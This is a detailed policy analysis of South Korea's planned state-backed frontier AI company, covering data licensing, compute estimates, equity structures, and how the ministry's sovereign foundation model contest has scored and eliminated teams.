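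Using existing works raises copyright problems. The American company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books, about $3,000 per book, by Lee's account. On the same assumption about length, that is about 31 won per token, almost 40 times what the ministry has budgeted. The settlement shows what a developer risks by training first and negotiating later, though it is not a market price and ordinary licences can cost far less. 이수화 (2026), in *[기고] AI 경쟁력 새 기준, 데이터 라이선싱*, a lawyer's column, argues that such lawsuits and the data contracts large technology companies now sign have made the old argument between fair use and infringement too narrow.

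Under the contest's rules, teams had to hand over the data they built with public money. Public agencies checked it for personal information and removed anything with a restrictive licence before releasing it. If the ministry wants the same for the frontier data it buys, publishers would have to let anyone in Korea download their works for free, and few would agree to that at $77 a book. If it drops the condition, its money will buy more data, but only one company will be able to use what the state paid for.

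The licences also have to name the right user. A consortium member that signs a contract with a publisher may be unable to transfer the rights to a company the consortium founds later. If the winner releases an open-weight model, a careful publisher will want to know whether the licence covers the thousands of companies that might build on it.

### What the package could train

The amount of computing in a training run is the number of GPUs multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

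최's June headline gives the speed of a Vera Rubin GPU as 35 quadrillion operations a second. This matches Nvidia's rating for training with four-bit numbers, which are imprecise. Developers have more experience with eight-bit numbers, but the chip runs half as fast with them, so 17.5 quadrillion (1.75 × 10¹⁶) is a safer figure.

No developer comes near the rated speed, because chips spend much of their time moving data and waiting for one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in 2024 to work out the share it achieved, which was about 17 percent of its chips' eight-bit maximum. Assume 20 percent for the Korean project, and a run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, that uses every chip:

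10,000 × (1.75 × 10¹⁶) × 0.20 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

A more skilful team that achieved 30 percent would reach 4.1 × 10²⁶, and also getting four-bit training to work would double that. Breakdowns, or splitting the chips between several cities, would lower the figure.

For comparison, training Kimi K2, the open-weight model Moonshot AI released in July 2025, took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. This figure comes from a common rule that multiplies six by the model's active parameters (the ones it uses for each token) and by the number of training tokens. Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies the ministry hopes to match, reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. Outsiders have to estimate the total for closed models such as Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in the same month. The research group Epoch AI put it at about 5 × 10²⁶.

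| Training run | Operations |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| A contest finalist's 1,000 B200s for 90 days | 7 × 10²⁴ |
| 7,000 B200s for 90 days | 4.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs for 90 days | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The 10,000 chips could repeat the main training of Kimi K2 in about a day. Both comparison models are more than a year old, and their successors have probably used more computing. But even a model that needed 30 times as much as Kimi K2 would take the Korean cluster only a month. The package should therefore be large enough to train a model comparable to the best Chinese open-weight models, the lower of the two goals officials have described.

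The cluster is too small to keep up with the richest American companies. Running nothing else, the whole cluster would need about five and a half months to match the computing estimated to have been used to train Grok 4, and the leading companies have added a great deal of computing since. Nvidia now ships seven times Korea's entire order every month.

The figures also give some reason to doubt the ministry's claim that 1,000 GPUs could not bring a company near the frontier. In theory, a finalist already has enough to train Kimi K2 twice in three months. But it doesn't have enough for all the work before and after the main training run. Developers train many trial models before choosing a design, and later use a lot of computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. A team with 1,000 chips has to choose between these, while one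 with 10,000 could do them at the same time and recover from a failed run. The larger cluster would therefore mainly help a team that already knows which experiments are worth running.

The purchased data would not be enough by itself either. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and the trillion new tokens and 1.56 trillion free ones together make up about a sixth of that. The winner would have to take the rest from the web or its own archives, or generate it, and that part carries most of the copyright risk. The purchased data would probably help most late in training, when developers often give their best material extra weight.

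If the new chips come into use only at the end of 2027, the model they train will appear in 2028 and compete with that year's models. The winner could train a first model sooner on the existing GPUs. If it could use all 7,000 in one place, and they were as fast as B200s, a 90-day run would provide about 16 times the computing used to train Kimi K2, or about 12 times with 5,000 GPUs. A developer that started in March could plausibly finish this first model before the end of 2027 and use what it learned to plan the run on the larger cluster.

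## The state's shares, the private money and the company that would hold them

By 6 December, the ministry had not announced the share price, the amount of private money or the type of company. The shares of the developer that the state and its private partners would each own depend on all three.

### How buying shares differs from giving a grant

With a grant, the state pays a developer's approved costs and gets no shares in the company. The developer repays nothing if it spends the money as agreed, although some Korean research programmes charge a fee on later sales. The state loses its money if the model fails, and any profit goes to the owners after tax.

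When the state buys shares, it becomes a part-owner. The company owes it no interest or repayment, so shares are less risky for the company than a loan. The state gets its money back only if the company pays dividends or somebody buys the shares. In a bankruptcy, shareholders are paid last, after the banks, suppliers and staff.

Suppose the state and private investors each put 4.7 trillion won into a new company and each own half. If the company is later worth 20 trillion won, the state's half is worth 10 trillion. If it is worth only 4 trillion, each half is worth 2 trillion, and each side has lost 2.7 trillion. If the state had given its money as a grant, the private investors would own the whole company in both cases. A bidder is therefore worse off with a share purchase than with a grant of the same size, unless the company ends up worthless.

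The state also controls grants and shareholdings differently. A ministry that gives a grant can write conditions into the contract and stop paying if the developer misses them, much as teams that fail a round of the foundation model contest lose their GPUs. A shareholder can vote at company meetings but cannot take its money back if a model is late. Under Korean company law, most decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but a merger or a change to the company's articles needs two-thirds. With half the votes, the state could block any decision but pass none alone. With 30 percent, it could not block a merger that all the other shareholders wanted. The investment contract could give the state further powers, such as a seat on the board, a veto over a sale, or the right to pay in stages as the developer reaches agreed goals.

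### What the public would get back

The law on the Future Response Fund allows, but does not require, its growth account to buy shares. The ministry chose shares over a grant partly to answer the charge of favouritism and partly, Nam reports, so that the public could eventually share in the returns.

Officials have not explained how that sharing would work. The simplest way would be to return dividends and the proceeds of any sale to the fund, where they could pay for later projects. Citizens would then benefit through public spending rather than direct payments.

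The shares would also have to rise in value before the public gained anything, because the state is borrowing at the same time. *빚 내 만든 저수지 vs 미래 종잣돈…162조 미래기금의 숙제* (여, 2026) describes a dispute over this a few days before the budget vote. Fifty-two economists objected that the government planned to put 104.4 trillion won into the fund's reserves while borrowing 100.1 trillion won for its general budget. They compared the average 4.07 percent the government paid on new bonds in October with the 3.85 percent it expected the reserves to earn. Ryu Deok-hyun, the president's fiscal adviser, replied that the reserves were financial assets that would not disappear, and that the economists were counting the debts but not the assets.

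The economists were criticising the reserves, but the same comparison applies to the AI shares. Borrowing 4.7 trillion won at 4.07 percent costs about 191 billion won a year. If the company paid no dividends for five years, the state's shares would have to be worth about 5.7 trillion won by then for the state to break even. With a 50 percent stake, the whole company would have to be worth 11.5 trillion won, compared with the 9.4 trillion that the state and its partners had put in.

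Ryu Deok-hyun's reply is weaker here than for the reserves, because most of the money would go into equipment that loses value quickly. If the company owned 3.85 trillion won of GPUs and wrote them off evenly over five years, it would record a cost of 770 billion won a year. The shares could hold their value only if the model, its customers and the company's staff became worth more than the value the chips had lost.

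### Which company the state would buy into

The ministry had still not chosen a structure when Bae spoke to parliament on 23 October, and 김's 3 December article on the final budget mentions no later decision. Much of the press had assumed there would be a special purpose company. In 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister, calls this a natural interpretation of the decision to buy shares, but does not confirm it.

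Another public fund, the National Growth Fund, provides examples of these choices. The fund finances advanced industries, and on 26 November it approved five investments and loans, including a direct investment in an existing company, an investment in a special purpose company and an investment through a separate fund (도, 2026, *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인*).

The direct investment was 400 billion won for HD Hydrogen, a shipbuilding group's subsidiary that plans to mass-produce fuel cells. The state could buy new shares in an existing AI developer in the same way. This would be the quickest route, since nobody would have to transfer the developer's staff, computers, customers and data licences. It would suit a startup that does little besides developing models.

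It would suit a large company badly. If SK Telecom won alone, for instance, the state would have to buy shares in the whole telephone business to support the company's AI work, or ask it to split off its AI unit first. The state would also have to agree with the existing owners on the company's value before the investment, and prevent them from spending the public money on something else. Rival companies in a consortium would be reluctant to invest in a firm that one of them already controlled.

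A special purpose company avoids most of these problems. It starts with no debts and no other business, so its accounts show where the public money goes, and each partner's share is based on what it contributes. But it also starts without engineers or a model. Its partners would have to lend or transfer both, and agree on who manages the company, before it could do useful work.

The National Growth Fund's example is HMG AI Factory, which Hyundai Motor Group set up to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group. Its shareholders are putting in 440.8 billion won, of which Hyundai affiliates provide 224.8 billion and a public fund provides 216 billion, or 49 percent. The company will borrow another 1.76 trillion won, including 1 trillion from the same public fund and the rest from private lenders. The public fund is supplying 55 percent of the total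 but holds slightly less than half the shares, which leaves Hyundai in control.

Lenders can accept so much debt because carmakers will pay the company rent. A company that spends its money on training a model has no such income at first, so the frontier AI project would have to rely much more on shareholders.

The ministry could also copy Hyundai's arrangement more closely by creating a company whose only business would be to own the chips and data and lease them to the lead developer. This would fit the budget well, because GPUs and data make up more than 99 percent of the planned spending. The state would own part of the company, which could lease the same chips and data to another developer if the first one failed. But the company would earn only rent, and the profits from a successful model would go to the developer's owners. That would defeat the aim of sharing the gains with the public,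 unless the lease also gave the company a percentage of the developer's revenue.

In the third route, the state would invest in the company through a fund manager. The National Growth Fund is investing 95 billion won in a small game developer, NX3 Games, through a single-project fund. A professional manager might be better than a ministry at negotiating with a company and deciding when to sell the shares. For the frontier AI project, though, the ministry would already have chosen the company by tender, so the manager would have less to do but would still charge fees.

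A special purpose company seems most likely if a consortium wins, and a direct investment if a startup wins. The ministry may not need to choose in advance. It has said single companies, consortiums and special purpose companies can all bid, so it could let each bidder propose a structure. That would make the bids harder to compare, because 4.7 trillion won would buy a different kind of asset in each.

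The government also has to decide who would hold and vote the state's shares. The science ministry understands the technology best, but it also regulates the industry, is running the tender and may become a customer. The Korea Development Bank has more experience as a shareholder and already runs the public fund that invested in Hyundai's company. But a bank has to protect its money, and it might want to sell the shares when the ministry thought national security required the state to keep them. If the bank held the shares but needed the ministry's consent to sell, the contract would have to specify who decides when they disagree.

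### How much the state would own

If all shareholders pay the same price per share, the state's stake is the money it puts in divided by the total value of what all shareholders put in, including any existing business. All amounts in the table are in trillions of won.

| Case | State | Private cash | Existing business | State's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal matching | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 | 50% |
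| 11 trillion won of private money | 4.7 | 11 | 0 | 29.9% |
| Equal matching, plus a business | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3 | 37.9% |
| The business counts towards the matching | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3 | 50% |
| 11 trillion won, plus a business | 4.7 | 11 | 3 | 25.1% |

Ryu's call for a "corresponding" sum from private investors most naturally means equal matching, or about 5 trillion won. Officials have not said whether a bidder's existing AI business would count towards its contribution. If it did, a bidder with a business worth 3 trillion won would need to add only 1.7 trillion in cash, leaving the company with 6.4 trillion won to spend at the start instead of 9.4 trillion.

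If the partners valued the business at 3 trillion won when a buyer would have paid only 1 trillion, the state would overpay for its shares. With equal cash matching, it would pay 4.7 trillion won for 37.9 percent of a company worth 10.4 trillion, a stake worth about 3.9 trillion. Korean law normally requires a court-appointed inspector or a licensed appraiser to check contributions other than cash. Even an honest appraiser would find an AI business hard to value, since a leading model may be out of date within months.

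### Where the 11 trillion won comes from

The 11 trillion won figure comes from Park Jeong-ha's questions to Bae at the October audit. 서 also puts the project's total value at 16 trillion won, but reports no statement from Bae confirming or rejecting the private sum. The ministry's public statements do not include the private sum, so it is safest to attribute it to Park.

The number may have been chosen with the law on public institutions in mind. Under that law, the Korean government may designate a company as a public institution if the state owns at least 50 percent of it, or if the state owns at least 30 percent and effectively controls it, for example by appointing its executives. Designation brings government supervision and disclosure duties, and in some categories limits on staffing and pay. Those limits would make it much harder for the company to hire AI engineers whom American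 companies also want.

To hold less than 30 percent with 4.7 trillion won, the state would need other shareholders to put in slightly more than 10.96 trillion, and the next round number is 11 trillion. No official has given this as the reason for the 11 trillion figure, and it may be a coincidence. But it would explain the gap between Ryu's figure and Park's. Equal matching could be the minimum for a bid, and 11 trillion the amount that would keep the company out of the public sector.

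There are cheaper ways to bring the state's stake below 30 percent. If private investors matched the state's cash equally, a bidder could also contribute a business valued at about 6.3 trillion won. Alternatively, the state could pay more per share than the private investors. If it put in half the cash for 30 percent of the shares, it would pay 2.3 times their price, and its 4.7 trillion won would buy shares worth 2.8 trillion. The other 1.9 trillion would in effect be a gift to the private shareholders, which would revive the complaint about favouritism that the share purchase was meant to answer.

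Loans would add to the private money without reducing the state's share of the company. If private investors bought 4.7 trillion won of shares and banks lent the company another 6.3 trillion, the private side would have supplied 11 trillion won, but the state would still own 50 percent. The notice therefore needs to define private investment as well as give an amount.

### What happened with the National AI Computing Center

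The ministry has already tried to build a public-private AI company, but at first nobody wanted to join. In January 2025 it announced the National AI Computing Center, a large data centre that would rent computing power to Korean companies and researchers. The project was worth up to about 2.5 trillion won, mostly to be funded by loans from state-owned banks. A special purpose company would own the centre, with 51 percent of its shares held publicly and 49 percent privately.

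About 100 companies and institutions sent letters saying they might take part, but none had submitted a bid when the call closed on 30 May 2025. The ministry reopened the call on the same main terms, and it closed again on 13 June without a bid.

The companies' first complaint was the public majority. Private partners would build and run the centre and provide almost half of its capital, but the public side could outvote them on prices, investment and management. The companies also worried about profits, since a public centre would be under pressure to rent out its GPUs cheaply.

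The second was a buyback duty, which gave the public side the right to require the private partners to buy its shares. For the companies, such a clause makes the state's investment work much like a loan. The state could keep its shares and the gains if the centre did well, or make its partners buy them if it did badly, leaving the partners to carry the state's losses as well as their own.

Another rule required Korean-made AI chips to supply half of the centre's computing by 2030. Most customers had already written their software for Nvidia's chips and wanted to use those, so the operator risked being unable to rent out half of its computing capacity.

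The ministry changed all of these terms and opened a third call on 8 September 2025. It cut the public stake to less than 30 percent, removed the buyback duty and dropped the quota for Korean chips. The new plan called for at least 15,000 GPUs by 2028. This time one bidder, a consortium led by Samsung SDS, applied before the deadline of 21 October. Its members included Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT, and it proposed a site in Haenam, on the south-west coast.

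The size of the state's stake is the most important similarity for the frontier AI project. If private investors matched the state's money equally, the state would hold 50 percent, almost the same as the 51 percent that companies refused in 2025. Under Park's figure, it would hold 29.9 percent, close to the stake they accepted. A buyback duty would worry companies even more this time because the sums are larger. If the state could demand its 4.7 trillion won back after five years with 4 percent annual interest, the private shareholders would owe it 5.7 trillion won, however little the shares were worth.

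Officials may still want a buyback clause, since it protects public money and would probably make the Korea Development Bank's financial review easier, but the experience of 2025 suggests that it could leave the ministry without a bidder. That would be a serious setback on this timetable, because almost five months passed between the first failed deadline and the Samsung SDS bid. If the frontier tender failed in mid-January and took as long to repair, the next bids would arrive in June.

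The precedent has limits, though. The ministry changed several terms at once, so nobody can tell which change persuaded Samsung SDS and its partners. Demand for computing power was also growing, and the government that took office in June 2025 had promised much more spending on AI, so better terms alone might not have been enough to persuade them in the spring.

The two projects also carry different risks. A data centre can rent its GPUs to many customers and may be able to replace any that leave. A frontier model could fail completely, or a foreign company could release a better one a month later. This should make companies more cautious than they were in 2025. But the state is offering far more money this time, and some companies may accept a large public stake to get access to 10,000 new GPUs.

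The better terms also drew only one bid. That was enough to start the computing centre, but the science ministry wants an open competition for the frontier AI project, partly to show that it has not picked a favourite. If all the strongest companies joined a single consortium again, the ministry would have little bargaining power over the share price or the state's rights.

### Why a company would put in its own money

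Companies still have little idea what they would get for their investment, as 유 complained in October. The ministry has so far talked more about the benefits to the country than about those to investors. Ryu has called the model a strategic asset and said that one comparable to China's best would solve a great many problems.

An investor needs customers, and the ministry's target makes them harder to find. Companies can download China's best open models for free, so they will pay for a Korean model that is only about as good if it offers something else, such as better Korean, reliable support or assurance that no foreign government can cut off access. These advantages matter to banks, hospitals and the armed forces, but they may not bring in enough money to repay a company that invested several trillion won.

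The government could help by buying the model's services. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer engineering professor at Keimyung University, told 김 that the government should be the first customer of Korean AI companies and buy commercial services instead of developing its own public chatbots. Ko was speaking about the industry as a whole, but a guaranteed government contract would make the frontier company's shares much easier to sell to investors. It would also create a conflict of interest, because the state would gain from high prices as a part-owner but lose from them as a customer. If it overpaid, half or more of the extra money would go to the private shareholders.

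Private shareholders could have a similar conflict. A telecoms or internet firm might join mainly to use the model in its own services, and so want it as cheaply as possible. If every partner received a free licence, the company would lose some of its best potential customers and might never pay a dividend. The private partners would still benefit through their own businesses, but the state would be left with shares in an unprofitable company. The investment contract could prevent this by requiring partners to pay the same prices as outsiders.

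### Whether companies could refuse

Park complained about the burden on business, and Bae's reported answers do not include a promise that companies could stay out without consequences. If private investors matched the state's money equally, they would need to find less than half of Park's figure of 11 trillion won, which would reduce the pressure on companies but not remove it.

Company directors have a legal reason to resist, because Korean law has required them since July 2025 to act loyally towards shareholders as well as the company. Shareholders could sue directors who put a trillion won into a state project without a convincing plan to earn it back. The ministry therefore has to offer terms that directors can defend as an investment, even if they privately regard the project as a patriotic duty. Those terms could include a minimum dividend or the right to sell the shares after a fixed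 period.

### How rivals would share their technology

In a consortium of AI developers, competitors would work in the same company. Each would bring methods it had kept secret, such as how it filters training data or recovers from a failed run. Its engineers would learn the other partners' methods, and some would later return to their original employers. A company that believed it was ahead would therefore have a reason to hold back its best work or its best engineers.

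The ministry has not answered this objection directly. According to 이, the ministry wants the technology and talent from the contest to carry over into the new project, but this aim gives a company no protection if the alliance breaks up.

Ordinary joint ventures deal with the problem by having each partner keep its existing technology and license it to the new company for that project only, while the company owns whatever its staff develop. This works better for patents and software than for know-how, which engineers carry in their heads. A consortium with one AI developer, a chip company, a cloud provider and several industrial customers would have much less of this trouble than one with three AI developers. But it would also bring together less of the country's AI talent, and concentrating that talent was one of the ministry's reasons for the project.

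A new company formed by large rivals may also need approval from the Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority. The standard review takes up to 30 days, and the commission can extend it by 90. If the partners applied after a February selection and the commission used the full period, they could not finish forming the company before June or July.

### Who would own the finished model

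If the state bought shares, it would own part of the company, but the company, not the state, would own the model's trained parameters. Even with 50 percent of the shares, the science ministry would need a licence, or enough votes to make the company agree, before it could copy the model to a military computer or publish it for anyone to download.

The ministry has not said who would own the model or who could use it. With a grant, the state could set out its rights in the grant agreement. Under Korean research law, the institution that does the work normally owns the results, but the agreement can require it to share them. Because the state would be buying shares instead, the ministry would have to negotiate similar rights in the investment contract, and private shareholders would lower their offers as a result.

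Whether to release an open-weight model is the decision that would affect the share price most. Publishing the parameters would let every Korean company build on a model that public money had helped pay for. It would also let competitors offer the same model without paying the company, which would then have to earn money from hosting, support and custom versions. The ministry wants the public to benefit from both a widely used model and rising shares, and an open release would probably help the first aim but hurt the second. The ministry could compromise by publishing a smaller model at once and the largest one a year or so later.

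The state also needs to plan for the company's bankruptcy or sale. In a bankruptcy, creditors could claim the chips and sell the model, and the state would be paid last, along with the other shareholders. If the company did well, the private partners might want to sell their shares to a foreign buyer. If the government sees the model as a strategic asset, it would want a permanent licence to use it, a securely stored copy of its parameters and a veto over foreign control of the company. Bidders need to see these terms before they price their offers, because the veto would make the company worth less to investors.

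## How the foundation model contest has judged its teams

The science ministry intends to use the results of the foundation model contest when it chooses the lead developer. The contest is the best-documented case of the ministry ranking AI developers. The ministry chose five of the 15 consortiums that applied to the contest in 2025.

The contest's 95 percent target is measured against leading models released in the previous six months, 이 reports, so a team that makes no progress falls further behind each round. The ministry also revises the tests about every six months, an approach it calls a "moving target".

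| Round | Result | Teams judged | Eliminated | B200 GPUs per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 January 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI | Naver Cloud, NC AI | about 500 |
| Second | 18 August 2026 | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif Technologies | Motif Technologies | 768 |
| Third | Mid-February 2027 (planned) | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | One team | about 1,000 |

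Teams could earn up to 100 points in both completed rounds: 40 for benchmarks (standard sets of tasks scored the same way for every model), 35 for a review by ten outside experts and 25 for tests by users. The contents of each part changed considerably between the rounds.

### The first round

LG AI Research won the first round with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the benchmark part of the score had three components. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, ran a test worth 10 points that covered mathematics, knowledge and long documents. Thirteen international benchmarks were worth another 20. The last 10 points depended on five benchmarks that compared each team's model with a leading foreign model.

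The teams chose those foreign models themselves. LG and Upstage both received all 10 points, and Vice Minister Ryu said that some teams, including LG, had matched or beaten their targets. Nominally, they had passed the 95 percent mark almost two years early. But Ryu acknowledged that a gap remained with the world's best models, so a team's result depended heavily on which model it had picked.

The experts read each team's technical report and the log files from its training runs. They gave LG 31.6 points out of 35, about 3 above the average. Forty-nine professional users, including heads of AI startups, then tried the models on purpose-built websites and judged how useful the models were and how cheap they were to run. LG received all 25 points, about 4 above the average.

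The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two. It dropped NC AI, part of a games group, because it had the lowest total score. It also dropped Naver Cloud, which finished among the top four, because its model did not meet the contest's independence requirement.

### What counts as a model built from scratch

The contest notice defined an independent model as one developed in Korea from design through pre-training, the main training run. This excluded models made by adapting foreign ones. Teams could use open-source designs and software, but they had to start training with fresh parameters rather than reuse those of an existing model. The ministry also required that no outside party be able to restrict the model's use, and that teams credit their sources and respect licences.

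Naver Cloud's model could handle video and sound as well as text. Such a model needs encoders, which turn pictures or sound into numbers the language model can process. According to Naver's technical report, its encoders used the parameters of an existing open model unchanged. In the briefing transcribed in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Ryu says that using outside encoders is common in the industry. The problem was that Naver had kept the encoders' parameters frozen instead of training them itself.

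Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones were a small part of the model. The ministry did not consider the reply because Naver sent it after the evaluation had begun. Ryu said that Naver had not asked about the encoders in advance, and that the notice and information sessions had explained the rule, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026).

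The ministry's decision follows from its own rule. Somebody else had trained those encoders to recognise images and sounds, and the contest was meant to show that Korean teams could do such work. The ministry was judging the model Naver had submitted, though Naver may well have been able to replace the encoders.

The penalty is harder to defend. Ryu accepted that the encoders had no licensing problem, so nobody could easily have stopped Naver from using them. The complaint did not concern the language model, which does most of the processing. The ministry still treated the breach as grounds for elimination, although the notice had not said how it would treat a partly borrowed model. By comparison, when experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, the ministry called this an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed.

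Ryu promised clearer guidelines for the second round, with points based on how much of the training a team had done itself. That would have been fairer to a team in Naver's position. However, the ministry's published breakdown of the second round lists only a check of minimum standards for independence, with no separate points for it. The rule therefore seems to have remained a pass-or-fail test, perhaps with a more detailed definition.

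### Motif's late entry

After eliminating two teams, the ministry opened one place to them, to the ten consortiums it had rejected in 2025, and to new applicants. Ryu promised that first-round results would not count against a returning team. Within three days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao, which runs Korea's main messaging app, said they would not apply, as The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reports. Many in the industry thought the risk of losing again outweighed the benefits.

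In February the place went to a consortium led by Motif Technologies, a startup that had failed to get into the contest in 2025. It planned a language model with 300 billion parameters and later versions that could control robots, according to The Korea Times' *National AI model project race heats up* (2026). The ministry promised Motif the same support and development time as the other teams and was willing to move the evaluation by about a month.

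Five of the eight reviewers who chose Motif had judged earlier stages of the contest, including three who sat on the first-round panel. This came out at a parliamentary audit in October, covered by 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. The agency that organises the reviews has 7,521 registered reviewers, but 57 percent had not reviewed anything in five years. Experienced reviewers know the rules and can compare teams over time, but when the same few people judge every stage, their preferences count repeatedly, and a team they have rejected has little reason to expect a different result.

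### The second round

Motif came last overall in August, although its model scored highest on the main international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The ministry had replaced the first round's 18 international benchmarks with this index. A private company in San Francisco calculates it by combining the results of nine tests, which cover work as an agent (carrying out tasks with software tools), coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. The index counted for 25 points and NIA's own test for 15.

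Motif 3 scored 47 on the index, compared with 37 for Upstage's model, 35 for SK Telecom's and 31 for LG's. The ministry itself said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from outside the United States and China (Kim, 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*).

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
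| SK Telecom | about 22.2 | about 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | about 22.6 | about 29.2 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The approximate figures, and LG's benchmark score, are calculated from the published totals, averages and partial scores.

Ten experts, five of them academics, read each team's documents and questioned its members. The organisers dropped the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest. For the user test, the ministry kept a panel of 49 professionals, whose ratings were worth 15 points, and added 185 members of the public, whose ratings were worth 10. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* explains that the ministry chose the public panel to match the population by sex and age, from teenagers to people in their sixties. Each person used the models and rated them from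 1 to 5.

Ryu said at the briefing on 18 August that Motif had done remarkably well on the global benchmark but had received low marks for usability, which carried considerable weight, according to 정 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] 독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다*. Motif accepted the result at first but filed an objection nine days later, although it said it would not take part in the third round (유 (2026), *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*). The ministry said it would look mainly for procedural faults and decide within 15 days. In November the third round still had only the three teams that advanced in August.

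### Why the benchmark leader lost

The user test decided the outcome. Without it, Upstage would have had 51.8 points out of 75, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1. LG would have been eliminated, and Motif would have narrowly missed first place.

The expert review was worth more points than any other human judgement, but it separated the teams less than the user test did. The best and worst scores were 2.4 points apart in the expert review and 5.0 points apart in the user test.

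Critics focused on the conversion of the index into points, which cut Motif's lead over LG from 16 to about 4. In Park (2026), in *[Op-Ed] Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, the columnist Park Yong-hoo complained that the ministry had not published the formula and suspected that NIA's test had reduced the lead. In *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defended the smaller gap as a sensible correction for an index whose score differences have no clear meaning.

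The published scores suggest that the ministry simply divided each team's index score by four, since the index runs to 100 and was worth 25 points. A quarter of Motif's precise score of 47.4 is 11.85, which rounds to the 11.9 points it received, and the same calculation fits the published average for the four teams. If so, the ministry made no special correction, and NIA's test had little to do with the smaller gap.

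This choice still affected which teams advanced. Since no Korean model scored above 47.4, every team received less than half of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6, and Motif would have advanced in LG's place. Both methods are reasonable, so a margin that depends on which one is used is weak evidence of which team is better.

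The user ratings are more informative about Motif. If the ministry also converted them proportionally, both panels gave Motif's model about 2.8 out of 5, while the best models received about 3.8 from the public and 3.9 from the professionals. With 234 participants, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain the differences of a point or less among the other three teams.

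The panels knew which company had made each model. Motif argued that well-known names had an advantage, and some of the remaining teams have asked the ministry to hide company names. Nobody has measured how much the names affected the scores. Bias towards large companies cannot fully explain Motif's lower score, because Upstage is also a startup and finished 4 points above it. However, Upstage had been in the contest from the start and was better known.

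The ratings also cover more than the model, because usability depends on the interface and the tools connected to the model, as Park Seung-hee, vice president of the data company Nara Knowledge Information, points out in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. A good model on an awkward website could lose to a weaker model on a well-designed one. A better test would give every model the same interface and count how many set tasks users completed. Lee Seung-hyun similarly recommends replacing general impressions with reproducible success rates.

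### Whether the benchmarks measured the right things

An outside company runs all the tests for the international index, so a team cannot just report its own best result. Foreign developers use the same index, and it is a far better guide to global standing than a comparison with a target the team has chosen.

Its main weakness for a Korean contest is that it tests only English text. NIA's test covers Korean, but all four teams scored between 12.7 and 13.4 out of 15, which leaves little room to distinguish them or detect further improvement.

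Teams can also train for a known test, which critics call "benchmaxing". The American data company AfterQuery approached contest teams around a conference in Seoul in July, offering data and methods that could raise particular scores, according to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. Lee Seung-hyun reports that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. Motif denied any special training to raise its score, and nobody has established wrongdoing.

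The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation, the crudest form of cheating. But according to an industry source, the company sees only a model's answers, so it can't check what the developer used for training. A team could improve its model on the kinds of task tested without memorising the questions. The model would really be better at those tasks, but perhaps no better at anything else.

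The experts' marks have a different problem, because they cover plans as well as results. Park Yong-hoo notes that the published comments praised Upstage for linking its model to the web portal Daum, SK Telecom for trials in defence and manufacturing, and LG for its strategy of working with international organisations. Such plans matter if the aim is to spread AI through industry, but a team can get credit for them before anyone knows whether they will work.

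Some of the disagreement is about the contest's purpose. The AI columnist 안, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argues in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* (2026) that eliminating any of the four would have caused an outcry, because the ministry had never properly defined what kind of project it was. Eliminating Motif would be hard to justify if the aim were to find the strongest model, but easier if it were to find a useful national service. The ministry has described its aims in both ways, and the 100-point scoring combines them without establishing which comes first.

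### Published scores and the stigma of losing

The ministry published the second-round scores in three stages. At the results briefing on 18 August it gave only the average for each part and the gap between first and last. Two days later, after growing criticism, it named the best team in each category. It released the totals on the evening of 27 August, after Motif demanded the details and the other teams agreed.

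The ministry chose secrecy because publication could harm companies. It had named the best performers after the first round, and it believed this had raised their reputation more than their scores justified and stigmatised the rest, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). In January, Ryu had also refused to give the other teams' totals, to avoid harming them directly or indirectly.

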